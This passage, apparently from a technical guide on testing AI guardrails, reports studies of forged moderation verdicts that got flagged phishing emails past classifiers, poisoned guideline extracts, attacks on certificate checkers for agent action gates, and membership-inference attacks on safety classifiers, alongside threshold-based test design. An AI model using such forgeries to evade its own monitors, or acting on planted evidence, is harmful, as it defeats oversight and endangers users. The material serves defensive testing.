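Li and colleagues tried eight forgeries of this general kind on harmful chatbot requests. Some added fields claiming that the content had approval, and others imitated the output of a previous moderation step. None got a request past Jev, and two raised the probability it assigned to a jailbreak attempt, by 0.10 and 0.15. The same forgeries got up to 9% of blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra changed its routed action on 7.5% of exact repeats with no attack, so the 9% may be mostly noise.

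Phishing emails gave a different result. Li and colleagues put a false moderation verdict and a false result from an earlier moderation service into the same email. These forgeries released 29% of the phishing emails that Jev had flagged, 33% of those flagged by GPT-6 Astra, 28% of those flagged by GPT-5.6 Sol, and 8% to 11% of those flagged by the three GLM models. Jev routed each unaltered email the same way every time the researchers resent it, so the attack caused its 29% release rate.

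Jev had flagged only 62 emails, and the 95% interval of 18% to 40% is too wide to rank Jev against the two GPT models. It also overlaps the interval for the more effective forgery alone, which released 24% of the emails, so combining the two forgeries may have added nothing.

Each percentage is a share of the emails that the system caught without the attack. Jev caught 62 of 100 phishing emails and lost 18 of them under attack, which leaves 44. The GLM models caught 77 to 81 and lost at most 11% of those, which leaves at least 68. These totals assume that the forgery didn't cause a guardrail to catch any email it had previously missed. The gap in protection under attack is therefore wider than it appears from the attack success rates alone.

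Jev released 10% to 24% of the emails it had flagged when the forged field contained a verdict on the email, such as a clean spam result (10%) or a threat level of "none" (13%). It released 3% to 5% when the field contained only a claim of authority, such as an administrator's approval. One possible reason is that only a verdict answers the question Jev has to answer. A tester should therefore write forgeries in the terms of the guardrail's own question. For the refund guardrail, "policy check: eligible" is probably a harder case than "approved by the manager".

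The name and position of the field also mattered. A forged verdict under a name resembling Jev's own output released 18%. A forged verdict buried one to three levels deep inside other fields released 3% to 5%. On GPT-6 Astra, burying it deeper raised the figure from 14% to 20%.

The usual fix is to store real verdicts where no sender can write and to treat everything in the message as an unverified claim. The tester can check this with two cases that contain the same verdict, one in the protected field and the other in the message. The verdict should count only when it is in the protected field.

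### When a model has to judge the evidence

Lookups can't settle every question about evidence, and the rest usually go to a language model. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, a preprint by Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), tested how well models recognise an altered source. The researchers wrote 500 patient cases and paired each with two extracts from a clinical guideline. One was genuine, and the other had a single alteration, such as a changed dose, a missing allergy warning or an invented citation. Each of 21 models had to choose the more trustworthy extract.

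Across 10,500 pairs, the models chose the genuine extract 59.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, reached 78.2%. Many of the 21 models were small or are now old, so the average is a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

The order of the extracts mattered more than which model was used. The models picked the first extract in 72.7% of pairs. They picked the genuine extract 82.3% of the time when it came first and 36.7% of the time when it came second. A tester who always put the genuine extract first would have reported 82% accuracy and concluded that the models were fairly good at the task. Omar and colleagues randomised the order, which removes the bias from the average. A stricter method is to send every pair in both orders and count the fabrication as caught only if the model picks the genuine extract both times.

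The kind of alteration also mattered. Models chose the altered extract 12% of the time when its only fault was a label marking it as an old version, 39% when it contained an invented citation and 62% when it lacked a safety warning. These figures are approximate, because the counts for the separate kinds add up to 12,002 pairs instead of 10,500. The pattern still makes sense, because a model can read a label but can notice a deleted warning only by comparing the two extracts closely or by knowing that the warning belongs there. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the two extracts as equivalent.

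A guardrail doesn't need medical knowledge to catch a deleted warning if it can get the publisher's own copy, because software can compare the two texts and report any difference. When a fabrication alters a genuine document, this comparison is likely to be more reliable than asking a model which version looks right.

Only two of the 21 models stated significantly higher confidence when they were right than when they were wrong, so a rule that sent only low-confidence choices to a person would have missed many of the errors.

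#### Altering the claim instead

The support check needs a model more often than the other checks do. This model, called a groundedness checker, takes a claim and a document and determines whether the document supports the claim. *AdvERSEM* (Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein, 2025) builds test cases for these checkers by altering the claim and leaving the document unchanged.

The method uses a language model to convert the claim into a graph of its meaning, which records who did what to whom. The model then changes one part of the graph and writes the result as a new sentence. For example, "the notice allows refunds within 60 days" could become a negated claim ("does not allow"), a hedged one ("might allow") or one with an added detail. Because each new claim contains one known change, the tester can see which kinds of change mislead the checker.

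The researchers turned 20 claims into 200 altered ones and checked them by hand. After they trained GPT-4o-mini on similar alterations, it judged 85% correctly, averaged over the kinds of change, about 10 points better than GPT-4o without such training. The size of the gap is uncertain because both models are old and the 200 claims came from only 20 originals.

The researchers first had GPT-4o check whether each altered claim had the intended label. It agreed with human annotators on 23 of 24 changes meant to preserve the right answer, but on only 13 of 33 meant to reverse it. Negating a minor detail, for instance, can leave a claim true, so anyone building a test should have people read every altered claim that is meant to be false.

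#### A supported claim can still be false

A perfect support check would only establish that the document supports the claim, not that the claim is true. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) show how large this gap can be in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They took 203 clinical questions with reports of real trials and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. Nine models then answered the questions.

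When the models had only the question, they often answered that they were uncertain. When they also had the altered trial reports, they mostly answered as if the evidence were sound, even for the poisons. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the treatment was implausible but still went on to treat the evidence as sound. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped a little, but no model chose "uncertain" much more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones, with average increases below 13 percentage points.

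These models were answering questions, not acting as guardrails, and none is among the strongest today. But a support check requires the same behaviour, since a checker told to judge a claim only against the document should accept that the trial favoured the bowling ball. The existence and origin checks cover whether the trial took place, and the contradiction check covers whether other trials disagree. None of the five checks will catch an error in a genuine document from a recognised issuer if nothing on file contradicts it.

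### Gates that demand certified evidence

Some developers go further and stop the assistant's own model from vouching for any fact. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, describe such a gate for agents that act on web pages and documents. It works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. A fixed list sets out the facts that must hold for that kind of action, for example that the recipient is trusted.
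3. Separate checkers read the page and issue a certificate for each fact they can confirm. The certificate records the source, the checker, its confidence and whether the source is trusted.
4. The gate allows the action if every fact on the list has a suitable certificate. Otherwise it blocks the action or asks the user.

For the kettle, the list might require that Notice 10 is in the official files, was in force on the day of purchase and covers refunds. If the assistant wrote that it had read the notice and found everything in order, the gate would ignore that statement.

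By design, no action runs without its certificates if the gate works as specified. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on 7,488 recorded tasks using certificates that were assumed to be correct, and no unsafe action passed. They treat the result as a check of the gate's logic only, since a real checker can issue a false certificate. The design depends on keeping the checker separate from the agent, since every unsafe action passed when the agent's model wrote its own certificates.

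The remaining risk comes from three kinds of error. A checker may certify something false, the list may omit a fact that matters, or a bug may let an action bypass the gate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsupported claim getting an action allowed is at most the sum of these:

P(wrongly allowed) ≤ P(list incomplete) + P(bug) + the sum of P(false certificate) over the unsupported facts

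Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund list is incomplete 2% of the time and a bug bypasses the gate 0.5% of the time. The request relies on two false claims, which their checkers would wrongly certify 1% and 3% of the time. The probability of a wrongful refund is then at most 6.5%, the sum of the four rates, so the tester needs to measure each of them.

The researchers wrote attacks on the checkers that used, for example, letters that look alike but have different codes, or page elements that exist only in the description for screen readers. At first, 15% of 1,500 attacks got an unsafe action past the gate. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did. The fixes targeted these attacks, so this result is weak evidence that the checkers would stop new ones. In a separate stress test of the software that reads the pages, none of 493 attacks on page content succeeded, but 428 of 600 attacks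 on metadata and structure did.

Using several checkers helps if they don't all fail together. With one checker, 40% of the attacks that planted a false belief got through, while with all three, none of 140 unsafe actions got through. If two independent checkers are each wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong on the same case only 1% of the time. But an attacker who controls everything both checkers read can fool them together. In one test on checkers without the fixes, this attack succeeded all 100 times.

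*Incomplete lists.* When GPT-5.4 wrote the lists for 12 new tools, it included only 46% of the facts that experts considered necessary, or 88% under looser matching. The lists were complete only after further repair and an expert's approval. A missing fact is easy to overlook in testing because the gate will seem to work on the facts it does check. A tester can look for gaps by starting with an action that should be allowed, making one relevant fact false at a time, and seeing whether the gate still allows it.

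A bug can let a call through unchecked. In the airline rules that Reddy and colleagues tested, this happened whenever a rule crashed. Test cases for this kind of bug include missing certificates, malformed certificates and a checker that doesn't respond.

A gate of this kind needs two separate tests. In the first, the tester supplies the certificates, so any unsafe action that passes is due to a fault in the gate or its list. In the second, the checkers read raw documents with planted faults, so the results also include the checkers' errors. Pooling the results would hide the failures in the second test among thousands of easy successes in the first.

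### Planted fabrications and unprompted errors

A guardrail also has to catch evidence that the assistant invents with no attacker involved. For example, the assistant might tell the customer about a Notice 10 that never existed. The catch rates above come mostly from planted faults, so they don't establish how well the same guardrails would catch such errors.

A guardrail's catch rate on planted faults may differ from its catch rate on an assistant's own errors, because the mix of faults may not be the same. In the clinical-records work, every output from the real model failed on format, while the planted adversaries never did. In an invented example, a guardrail catches 99% of citations to missing sources and 60% of real citations that don't support the claim. On a planted set with equal numbers of each, it catches 79.5%. If nine in ten of the assistant's own errors are real citations that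 don't support the claim, and the rest are citations to missing sources, it catches only about 64% of them.

A separate catch rate for each type of fault lets the tester correct for the mix of faults, but not for how hard they are to catch. A planted citation to "Notice 9999" is easier to catch than a plausible notice number the assistant made up. The support check may also use the same model as the assistant, or a closely related one, and could then repeat the misreading that caused the error.

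The direct test is to compare how often the guardrail catches planted errors and unprompted ones. The tester takes a random sample of the assistant's ordinary answers, has people check every source they cite, and sorts the errors into the five faults. Sampling only from complaints would miss errors that nobody noticed. The tester then runs the guardrail on both sets of errors and compares the catch rates for each fault. Spivey and Huang list a trial with several families of real models first among their next experiments.

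## Why inputs near the threshold are informative

A test result is more useful when the tester couldn't have predicted it, and the least predictable results usually come from inputs that score near a threshold. If the guardrail that screens supplier emails blocks a crude demand for money, the tester learns almost nothing, because nearly any guardrail would have blocked it. The same is true when a routine invoice passes.

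### Predictable results carry little information

Suppose the tester grades fraudulent emails by the strength of their harmful signal, for example how hard they press staff to skip the confirming phone call. The guardrail rarely flags the weakest ones (sends them to review or blocks them) and nearly always flags the strongest. A logistic curve is a common model of what happens in between:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − t)))

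Here p is the probability that the guardrail flags an email, s is the strength of the signal in that email, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The threshold's position, t, is the strength at which the guardrail flags half the emails. The slope, k, is large if p climbs from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of strengths. The company set its review threshold at a score of 0.35, but it doesn't know t, which is how strong the signal has to be for the score to reach 0.35.

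Fisher information measures how much one result is expected to narrow down an unknown number such as t. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Let y be 1 if the guardrail flags the email and 0 if it doesn't. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the result, is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).
2. When t increases slightly, p changes at the rate −kp(1 − p). The log-likelihood therefore changes at the rate −k(y − p).
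3. Fisher information is the average square of that rate. The difference y − p equals 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p, so its average square is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).
4. Multiplying by k² gives the information from one email: k²p(1 − p).

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an email that the guardrail flags half the time, 0.09 for one it flags 90% of the time, and 0.0099 for one it flags 99% of the time. The first email therefore carries about 25 times as much information about t as the last.

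The standard error of the estimate of t is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If k is 10 and signal strength runs from 0 to 1, then 100 emails with p = 0.5 give a standard error of 0.02. With 100 emails at p = 0.99, the standard error is 0.10, and the tester would need about 2,500 such emails to reach 0.02.

The formula comes from a branch of educational testing now called item response theory. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, showed that the relation between a candidate's score and underlying ability depends on the difficulty of the questions and the correlations between them. Hambleton, in *Comparison of CTT and IRT*, dates Allen Birnbaum's first logistic models of test questions to technical reports from 1957 and 1958. Birnbaum (1968), *Some Latent Trait Models*, gives a fuller account, in which each question has a difficulty and a slope. Birnbaum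 divides the rate at which the expected score rises with ability by the standard deviation of the score, and defines information as the square of the result. For a single logistic question, this is k²p(1 − p). In a guardrail test, the guardrail is the candidate, each fraudulent email is a question, and blatant frauds are questions that every candidate gets right.

The factor of 25 assumes a logistic curve. Birnbaum notes that a suitably scaled logistic curve always stays within 0.01 of the cumulative normal curve. But the normal curve gives a factor of only about 9, because the factor depends heavily on how the curve approaches 0 and 1. Few tests are large enough to tell the two curves apart, so 25 is best taken as an illustration.

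How informative an input is depends on the slope, meaning how sharply the probability changes with ability, as well as on whether the probability is near one half. Birnbaum points out that a question measures nothing if candidates of every ability have the same chance of getting it right. A garbled email that good and bad guardrails alike flag half the time is such a question. Doubling the slope quadruples the information, so a clearly written email that scores near the threshold is more informative than a muddled one with the same score.

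Cases exactly at t also can't show how steep the curve is. Under the logistic model, the most informative cases for estimating k are those that the guardrail flags about 8% or 92% of the time. A tester who wants to estimate both t and k therefore needs cases on both sides of the threshold.

### Small shifts change only nearby decisions

Suppose a fraudster adds a sentence that lowers every email's score by 0.05. The table uses invented counts to show what happens to 1,000 fraudulent emails under the company's two thresholds.

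| Original score | Emails | Action before | Action after |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.35 | 300 | pass | pass |
| 0.35 to below 0.40 | 40 | review | pass |
| 0.40 to below 0.70 | 260 | review | review |
| 0.70 to below 0.75 | 30 | block | review |
| 0.75 and above | 370 | block | block |

Adding the sentence changes the routed action for 70 of the 1,000 emails. All 70 started within 0.05 of a threshold. If review counts as caught, only the 40 in the second row affect the catch rate, which falls from 70% to 66%.

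A tester who drew 50 of the 1,000 emails at random would expect to see two of those 40. About one time in eight, the tester would see none and might conclude that the sentence does nothing. Testing the 40 emails that score from 0.35 to just under 0.40 would show the effect in every one.

Real attacks move some scores more than others, but the same reasoning applies to each email. The decision changes only if the attack moves the score across the threshold. Azizi and colleagues found this pattern in their jailbreak tests. It would also explain why Jev's scores changed far more often than its routed actions when Li and colleagues repeated identical inputs. Most of the scores were probably too far from a threshold for random variation to move them across it.

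Software testers reached a similar conclusion about fixed rules. Suppose a rule should send every invoice of 10,000 euros or more to a person, but the programmer typed 10,500. The program still handles invoices of 200 and 50,000 euros correctly. Only an invoice from 10,000 to just under 10,500 exposes the mistake. If the programmer typed "more than 10,000" instead, only an invoice of exactly 10,000 exposes it.

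White and Cohen (1980), in *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing*, treat a program's branching statements as dividing its possible inputs into domains, one for each path through the program. Their strategy generates test points to look for errors in those divisions. Kaner, in *Teaching Domain Testing*, lists boundary analysis among the names for this family of methods and describes it as stratified sampling, in which the tester picks a few cases from each group of inputs. But picking them from anywhere in the group isn't enough. Zhao, Lyu and Min (2003), in *A New Software Testing Approach Based on Domain Analysis of Specifications and Programs*, found that partition testing, which divides the inputs into such groups, is relatively poor at detecting small shifts in a boundary.

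### Shared results can't separate two systems

Suppose the company is choosing between guardrails A and B and runs both on the same 1,000 fraudulent emails. Both catch 700, both miss 240, only A catches 40, and only B catches 20. The catch rates are 74% and 72%, and the difference comes entirely from the 60 emails on which the guardrails disagree. The other 940 affect only how large the gap is as a percentage, because 20 emails is two points out of 1,000 but would be ten points out of 200.

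Paired statistical tests rely on such disagreements, and so does an early method for choosing which examples to label. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) describes "query by committee", an algorithm by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky. The algorithm picks two classifiers that fit the labels collected so far, and a person labels a new example only if the two disagree about it.

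Lewis and Gale's own method, uncertainty sampling, needs only one classifier. In each round, the classifier scores all the unlabelled texts, a person labels a few of those closest to a probability of 0.5, and the classifier trains again on the enlarged set. They tried it on about 319,000 news headlines, looking for ten topics that each appeared in fewer than 1 in 200 headlines. In most cases, training on fewer than 1,000 headlines chosen this way worked as well as training on 100,000 or more chosen at random, and the largest reduction in the number of labelled headlines needed was about 500-fold. These reductions may partly reflect a weakness in their classifier. For six of the ten topics, it did better after training on 999 chosen headlines than on the whole collection, and they suspect that their way of selecting words worked badly on large sets.

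Guardrails often disagree on inputs near a threshold, because two guardrails with similar scores will mostly differ where one is just above its threshold and the other just below. But they can also disagree on inputs that are not near a threshold. Llama Guard 3 missed most of the planted instructions that the general models caught because it checks for different things, and a tester who used only near-threshold cases could have overlooked much of that difference.

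### Hard examples and memorised training data

A privacy attack on safety classifiers uses the same idea. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Such attacks usually focus on examples the model handles with high confidence. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) instead chose the examples on which a classifier was least confident.

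The researchers trained a target classifier and a reference classifier on separate data. They used a third classifier, trained on another set, to rank the candidate conversations by the probability it gave to the correct label, and kept the lowest-ranked ones for each label. They then compared the target's confidence in the correct label with the reference's on each of these conversations. Both classifiers are confident on easy conversations, so comparing them there reveals little. But if the target is confident on a hard conversation, where the reference is unlikely to be, the target has probably memorised the answer.

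On a classifier that detects users in emotional distress, the attack identified 19% of the distress conversations used in training at a 5% false-positive rate, 3.5 times the share the standard attack found. Across all four language models tested, the attack worked best on the 10% of examples with the lowest confidence and was closer to chance on the 10% with the highest.

The result is good evidence that easy examples carry little information. It is weaker evidence that near-threshold cases are informative, because Hughes and colleagues define boundary examples as those where the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. An unsafe conversation that the classifier rates 2% likely to be unsafe counts as a boundary example, although 2% is far from 50%. The selection may therefore have included confident mistakes as well as close calls.

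The 19% also applies only to the conversations that the researchers selected, not to the whole training set. The paper reports 20 selected examples per label, so a 5% false-positive rate is only one or two conversations. All the classifiers were trained locally on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and the attack needs the classifier's probabilities and a suitable reference model.

The researchers added random noise to the classifier's output as a defence. Moderate noise weakened the attack by 2 to 5 percentage points on their main measure and reduced accuracy by less than one point. Small amounts of noise can change only decisions near the threshold, so a company that adopts this defence should measure how often the noise flips decisions there rather than rely on average accuracy.

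### A theorem about attacks at the boundary

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove a result that connects the damage from attacks to the decision boundary. It uses three quantities:

- E₀, the ordinary excess risk, is the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs minus the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve.
- B, the boundary susceptibility, is the share of inputs for which some permitted change would alter the classifier's answer.
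- E_r, the adversarial excess risk, is the error rate when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each input, minus the same lowest ordinary error rate.

The theorem states that, for any classifier:

½(E₀ + B) ≤ E_r ≤ E₀ + B

The proof considers one input at a time. If no permitted change alters the classifier's answer, the ordinary error rate applies. If some change does alter it, the attacker can always get a wrong answer, whichever label is right. Even the best classifier would sometimes be wrong on an input whose label is uncertain, but at most half the time, so the excess error for that input is between ½ and 1, which is why the lower bound contains a ½.

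If a guardrail's ordinary excess risk is 2% and a permitted change could alter its answer on 10% of emails, its adversarial excess risk is between 6% and 12%. An exact formula from earlier work, which Zhang, Peng and Yang also quote, gives the adversarial excess risk as the ordinary excess risk plus the share of inputs that are susceptible but correctly classified. If that share is 9% of emails, the adversarial excess risk is 11%. When ordinary errors are rare, almost all the adversarial excess risk comes from inputs that an attacker can push across the boundary.

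The paper's experiments use simulated data and a set of 569 breast cancer cases and don't test guardrails, but its theorem is more general. The paper defines permitted changes as all those within a fixed distance of the input, but the proof would also work if they were a list of sentences the fraudster may add. The proof requires that the fraudster may also leave the email unchanged, that no permitted change alters the correct label, and that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input.

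A tester can't determine B from the scores, because closeness in score differs from closeness in input. An email that scores 0.90 may pass after the fraudster adds one well-chosen sentence, while an email that scores 0.37 may stay in review whatever the fraudster adds. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured closeness in input for networks that classify small photographs. Starting from 100 correctly classified photographs, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then for the smallest change in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. For a network with ordinary training, the changes became noticeable to the eye only after about 50 such directions. Text is harder to alter unnoticed, so the finding may not carry over to emails, but it is still a reason to attack some high-scoring cases too.

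### Where near-threshold evidence misleads

The most common mistake is to report a catch rate from near-threshold cases as if it were the guardrail's catch rate in ordinary use. Lewis and Gale take half of each batch from just above 0.5 and half from just below. If a tester does the same around the review threshold, with 50 fraudulent emails on each side, the catch rate without an attack will be 50% for any guardrail, because the tester chose that split. Near-threshold cases also make attack success rates misleading. The sentence that lowers every score by 0.05 succeeds on all 40 caught emails just above the review threshold, but on only 40 of the 700 caught emails overall, or 6%.

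Lewis and Gale wrote that estimating a classifier's effectiveness from a non-random sample would require new methods, and they measured their own classifiers on 51,991 headlines they had set aside at random.

People also disagree more about the labels of borderline cases. Hughes and colleagues describe low agreement between annotators as typical of contested safety cases, and in one of their datasets the category "controversial topics" leaked the most about its training data on all four models. Wrong labels make real differences between guardrails look smaller. Suppose one guardrail is right on 70% of near-threshold cases and another on 60%, but 15% of the labels are wrong at random. Their measured accuracies are then 64% and 57%, a gap of seven points instead of ten. Detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many cases.

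Dropping every disputed case would restore the gap but might also remove the cases that the company most needs to understand. Some cases score near the threshold because they are difficult for the guardrail, even though people can label them easily. A plainly fraudulent email that scores 0.36 is one example. Synthetic cases are useful here because the tester can write them so that the right answer is clear to people even when the score is middling.

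Which cases are near the threshold also depends on the guardrail. Suppose guardrails A and B are equally good, and the tester picks emails that score close to A's threshold. A will be right about half the time because of how the tester picked them. B may classify many of the same emails correctly with scores far from its own threshold, and so look much better. Picking emails that score close to B's threshold would reverse the result. Some guardrails, such as prompted models with very coarse scores, have hardly any near-threshold cases to pick.

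The most serious gap in testing near the threshold is that it misses harmful inputs the guardrail passes with a very low score. In the company's original test, 8 of the 20 missed emails scored below 0.20, and a set of inputs within 0.05 of the review threshold would have contained none of them. The logistic model doesn't account for such misses either, because under it a strong enough signal nearly always leads to a flag. A fraudulent email in a language the guardrail handles badly can have a very strong signal and still score 0.02.

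### Choosing cases to fit the question

| Question | Cases to use |
|---|---|
| How strong must the harmful signal be before the guardrail flags an email? | Near the threshold, on both sides |
| Did an update or an added sentence move the scores slightly? | Near the threshold, with the same cases before and after |
| How unstable are the routed actions at their worst? | Near the threshold, with each case sent several times |
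| What share of attacks does the guardrail catch? | A broad sample of harmful cases, chosen without looking at scores |
| Which of two guardrails catches more? | The same broad sample for both |
| How many honest emails will staff have to review? | A random sample of real traffic |
| Does any kind of fraud pass with a score close to zero? | Harmful cases from every attack family, chosen without looking at scores |

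The company could run a few dozen near-threshold cases after every change to the guardrail's prompt or model, since these cases are the most likely to reveal a small shift. The broad sample costs more to label, so the company might save it for choosing a guardrail, major updates, and any change that shifts the near-threshold results more than expected.

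## Building cases on both sides of the threshold

If a test case includes the number that a fixed rule compares with the threshold, the tester can build near-threshold cases by setting that number directly. If the guardrail computes the score itself, the tester has to search for inputs that score just above and just below the threshold.

### Numbers that arrive with the case

Suppose suppliers change their bank details by sending a scanned form. A model reads the form and gives a confidence score for its reading of the account number. A fixed rule lets the change go ahead if the score is 0.70 or higher, and otherwise sends it to a person. A high score here counts in favour of the change, unlike a high harm score, which counts against an email.

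| Stated confidence | Expected action | Mistake the case would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | review | The threshold is too low |
| 0.70 | pass | The programmer typed "more than" instead of "at least" |
| 0.71 | pass | The threshold is too high |
| 0.696 | review | The software rounds to 0.70 before comparing |
| missing | review | The software fills the gap with a passing value |
| 1.7 | review, with an error logged | Nothing checks that the number is possible |

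The tester should take the expected actions from the company's policy, not from the code. For example, if the company has decided to round to two decimals first, 0.696 should pass.

The 0.70 case can also fail because of how computers store numbers. Many models output 32-bit numbers, and 0.70 in that format is about 0.69999999. If the threshold is stored as a more precise 64-bit 0.70, the score will fall just below it.

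The tests should include more than one impossible value. If the model's developer switches to percentages, a confidence of 45% arrives as 45, which is far above 0.70. Another impossible value is NaN ("not a number"), which software produces when a calculation has no valid result. Checking whether NaN is below 0.70 returns false, so a rule that sends changes to a person only when the confidence is below 0.70 will let the change through without review.

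Testers typically find boundaries by hand from the software's specification, according to the tutorial *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021). If a rule has no specification, they can search for its boundaries with the program derivative, which is the distance between two outputs divided by the distance between their inputs. If a changed action counts as a distance of 1, the inputs 0.69 and 0.70 give a derivative of 1 / 0.01, or 100, and the inputs 0.70 and 0.71 give 0. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) describes a program that generates many input pairs, keeps the promising ones and groups similar pairs, leaving the tester a short list to read.

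### Changing only the stated number

In the next test, the tester sends the same form twice, changing only the stated confidence from 0.55 to 0.95. If the action changes, the guardrail relies on a number that someone else may control.

Under a fixed rule, the action should change when the confidence score crosses the threshold, so the useful question is who can set the score. If it comes straight from the company's own model, the risk is that the model is wrong. If the software also accepts a score that the supplier typed into the form, a fraudster can choose the result.

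A guardrail that is a language model may read the number along with the rest of its input, even if nobody meant it to. The tester should try several values, such as 0.55, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.95, and send each one several times. A jump in score between 0.69 and 0.71 suggests that the guardrail is applying a threshold to the number, while a gradual change suggests that it treats the number as one piece of evidence among others.

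The forged moderation result that got 24% of flagged phishing emails past Jev included a favourable label, the name of a supposed provider and a stated confidence of 0.97, so the 24% doesn't show what the stated confidence contributed. For a different set of forgeries, Li and colleagues wrote three verdicts, each with and without the 0.97, which is the right design for isolating its effect.

### Limits that depend on another field

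The threshold for one value can depend on other values in the same case. *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* gives the example of dates, where whether day 29 is valid depends on the month and year. Testing the day alone would miss mistakes that appear only in February.

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) studies the same problem in a gate that decides whether an AI agent may act on a record from a tool. In its example, the agent tries to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The limit is 0.60 if the score came from a credit check and 0.52 if it came from a sanctions screen. The record lists the credit check as the source, but that label may be out of date, and the true score may be up to 0.10 higher.

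| True source | True score 0.46 | True score 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit check (limit 0.60) | within the limit | within the limit |
| Sanctions screen (limit 0.52) | within the limit | over the limit |

With these limits, either error alone is harmless, but the two together make the approval unsafe whenever the recorded score is above 0.42 and no higher than 0.50. A tester who tried only 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61 with the correct label would miss this failure, so tests need to vary the score and the label together.

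The researchers' certified gate allows an action only if it would be safe for every plausible version of the record. If the policy exists as code, the gate checks each possible source with the worst possible score. If there are only labelled examples, the researchers train a gate on them and allow an action only when its score exceeds the threshold by more than the permitted drift could lower it. They compared these designs with an ordinary learned gate, which evaluates the record as it stands.

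One comparison used 6,032 records that were safe as written but unsafe in some plausible version. The learned gate allowed 99.3% of them, and the certified gate, working from the policy code, allowed none. The selection nearly guaranteed this result, because the researchers chose records that an accurate ordinary gate should allow and a certified gate must refuse.

A test with an attacker is more informative. The attacker knew how the gate worked and searched for changes, within the permitted errors, that would make the gate allow an unsafe action.

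| Setting | Unsafe actions allowed, learned gate | Unsafe actions allowed, certified gate | Safe actions allowed, certified gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1.7% | 0% | 49.5% |
| Server monitoring | 15.0% | 0% | 28.0% |
| Security operations | 4.3% | 0% | 23.0% |

The last column counts only actions that were safe in every plausible version of the record. The certified gate removed the errors but refused at least half of these safe actions, which is a major drawback.

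The learned gate did much worse when the researchers tested it with a policy threshold that they had held out of training. Under attack, it allowed 47.5% of the unsafe actions. Its accuracy on unaltered records was still 95%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the failures. The certified gate again allowed no unsafe actions.

Certifying a learned gate guarantees that its answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. On the same card-transaction data as the 6,032 records, 8.2% of what one certified learned gate allowed was unsafe in some plausible version, because the gate had learned the policy imperfectly.

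The guarantee also covers drift only up to the permitted 0.10. When Delattre and colleagues let the score drift by 0.11, 4.6% of the certified gate's approvals in finance and 8.3% in server monitoring were unsafe, and at 0.50 nearly all were. In the card data, a record about ten seconds old could have drifted by more than 0.10. A test of such a gate therefore needs cases just inside and just outside the permitted drift, and a measurement of how much real records drift.

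An attacker can also try to cause refusals. When the researchers tested the certified gate with records chosen to lie near the limits, the share it refused rose from 41% to 99%. The gate allowed nothing unsafe, but every refused action goes to a person.

The researchers wrote most of these policies themselves, and they didn't measure how often such combined errors occur in deployed systems.

### Scores that the guardrail computes

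A tester can't set a computed score directly, but can find suitable cases in five steps. Suppose the company wants emails that score near its block threshold of 0.70.

1. Score a large pool of harmful and harmless emails once each.
2. Keep those within a stated band, such as 0.65 to 0.75.
3. Score the kept emails several more times and average the new scores, leaving out the first one. Drop any email whose average is outside the band.
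4. Make controlled changes to the remaining emails to form straddling pairs.
5. Score the finished set again before adding any attack, and report how many cases are in the band and on which side.

The repeats in step 3 are necessary because many guardrails give the same email slightly different scores on each run. For example, an email's scores might average 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.03, which puts the 0.70 threshold two-thirds of a standard deviation below the average. If the scores follow a normal curve, about 25% fall below the threshold. Of 100 such emails that all scored above 0.70 on the first run, about 25 would drop from block to review on the second. A tester who had added an attack between the runs might attribute all 25 drops to the attack.

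Random variation also brings the wrong emails into the band. An email that averages 0.80 will score 0.75 or less about 5% of the time. If the pool has 2,000 of these and 200 that average 0.70, about 96 of the 2,000 and 181 of the 200 will land in the band, so more than a third of the selected emails won't belong there. Averaging five new scores cuts the standard deviation to about 0.013, so an email that averages 0.80 will almost never appear to be in the band.

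#### Forming the pairs

The two inputs in a straddling pair should differ by one controlled change that moves the score across the threshold. To find that change, the tester can start with two versions of an email that are further apart. Suppose one version presses staff to skip the confirming phone call and scores 0.81, a milder version scores 0.58, and the two differ in eight phrases. The tester puts the eight edits that turn the milder version into the stronger one in a fixed order, applies the first four to the milder version, and scores the result. If the score is above the 0.70 threshold, there is a crossing within the first four edits. Otherwise, there is one within the last four. Two more rounds of halving leave two versions that differ in a single phrase and score on opposite sides of the threshold.

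*Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) presents algorithms that automate this kind of exploration by searching a classifier's possible inputs for the places where it changes from one class to another. The algorithms work with classifiers that take a list of features. But there is no obvious midpoint between two emails, so the tester has to create one from an ordered list of edits.

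Each member of a pair should be clearly on its own side of the threshold. With five scores per email and a standard deviation of 0.03, emails averaging 0.69 and 0.71 could easily be on the wrong sides. Averages of 0.67 and 0.73 are each more than two standard errors from the threshold, so that pair is much safer.

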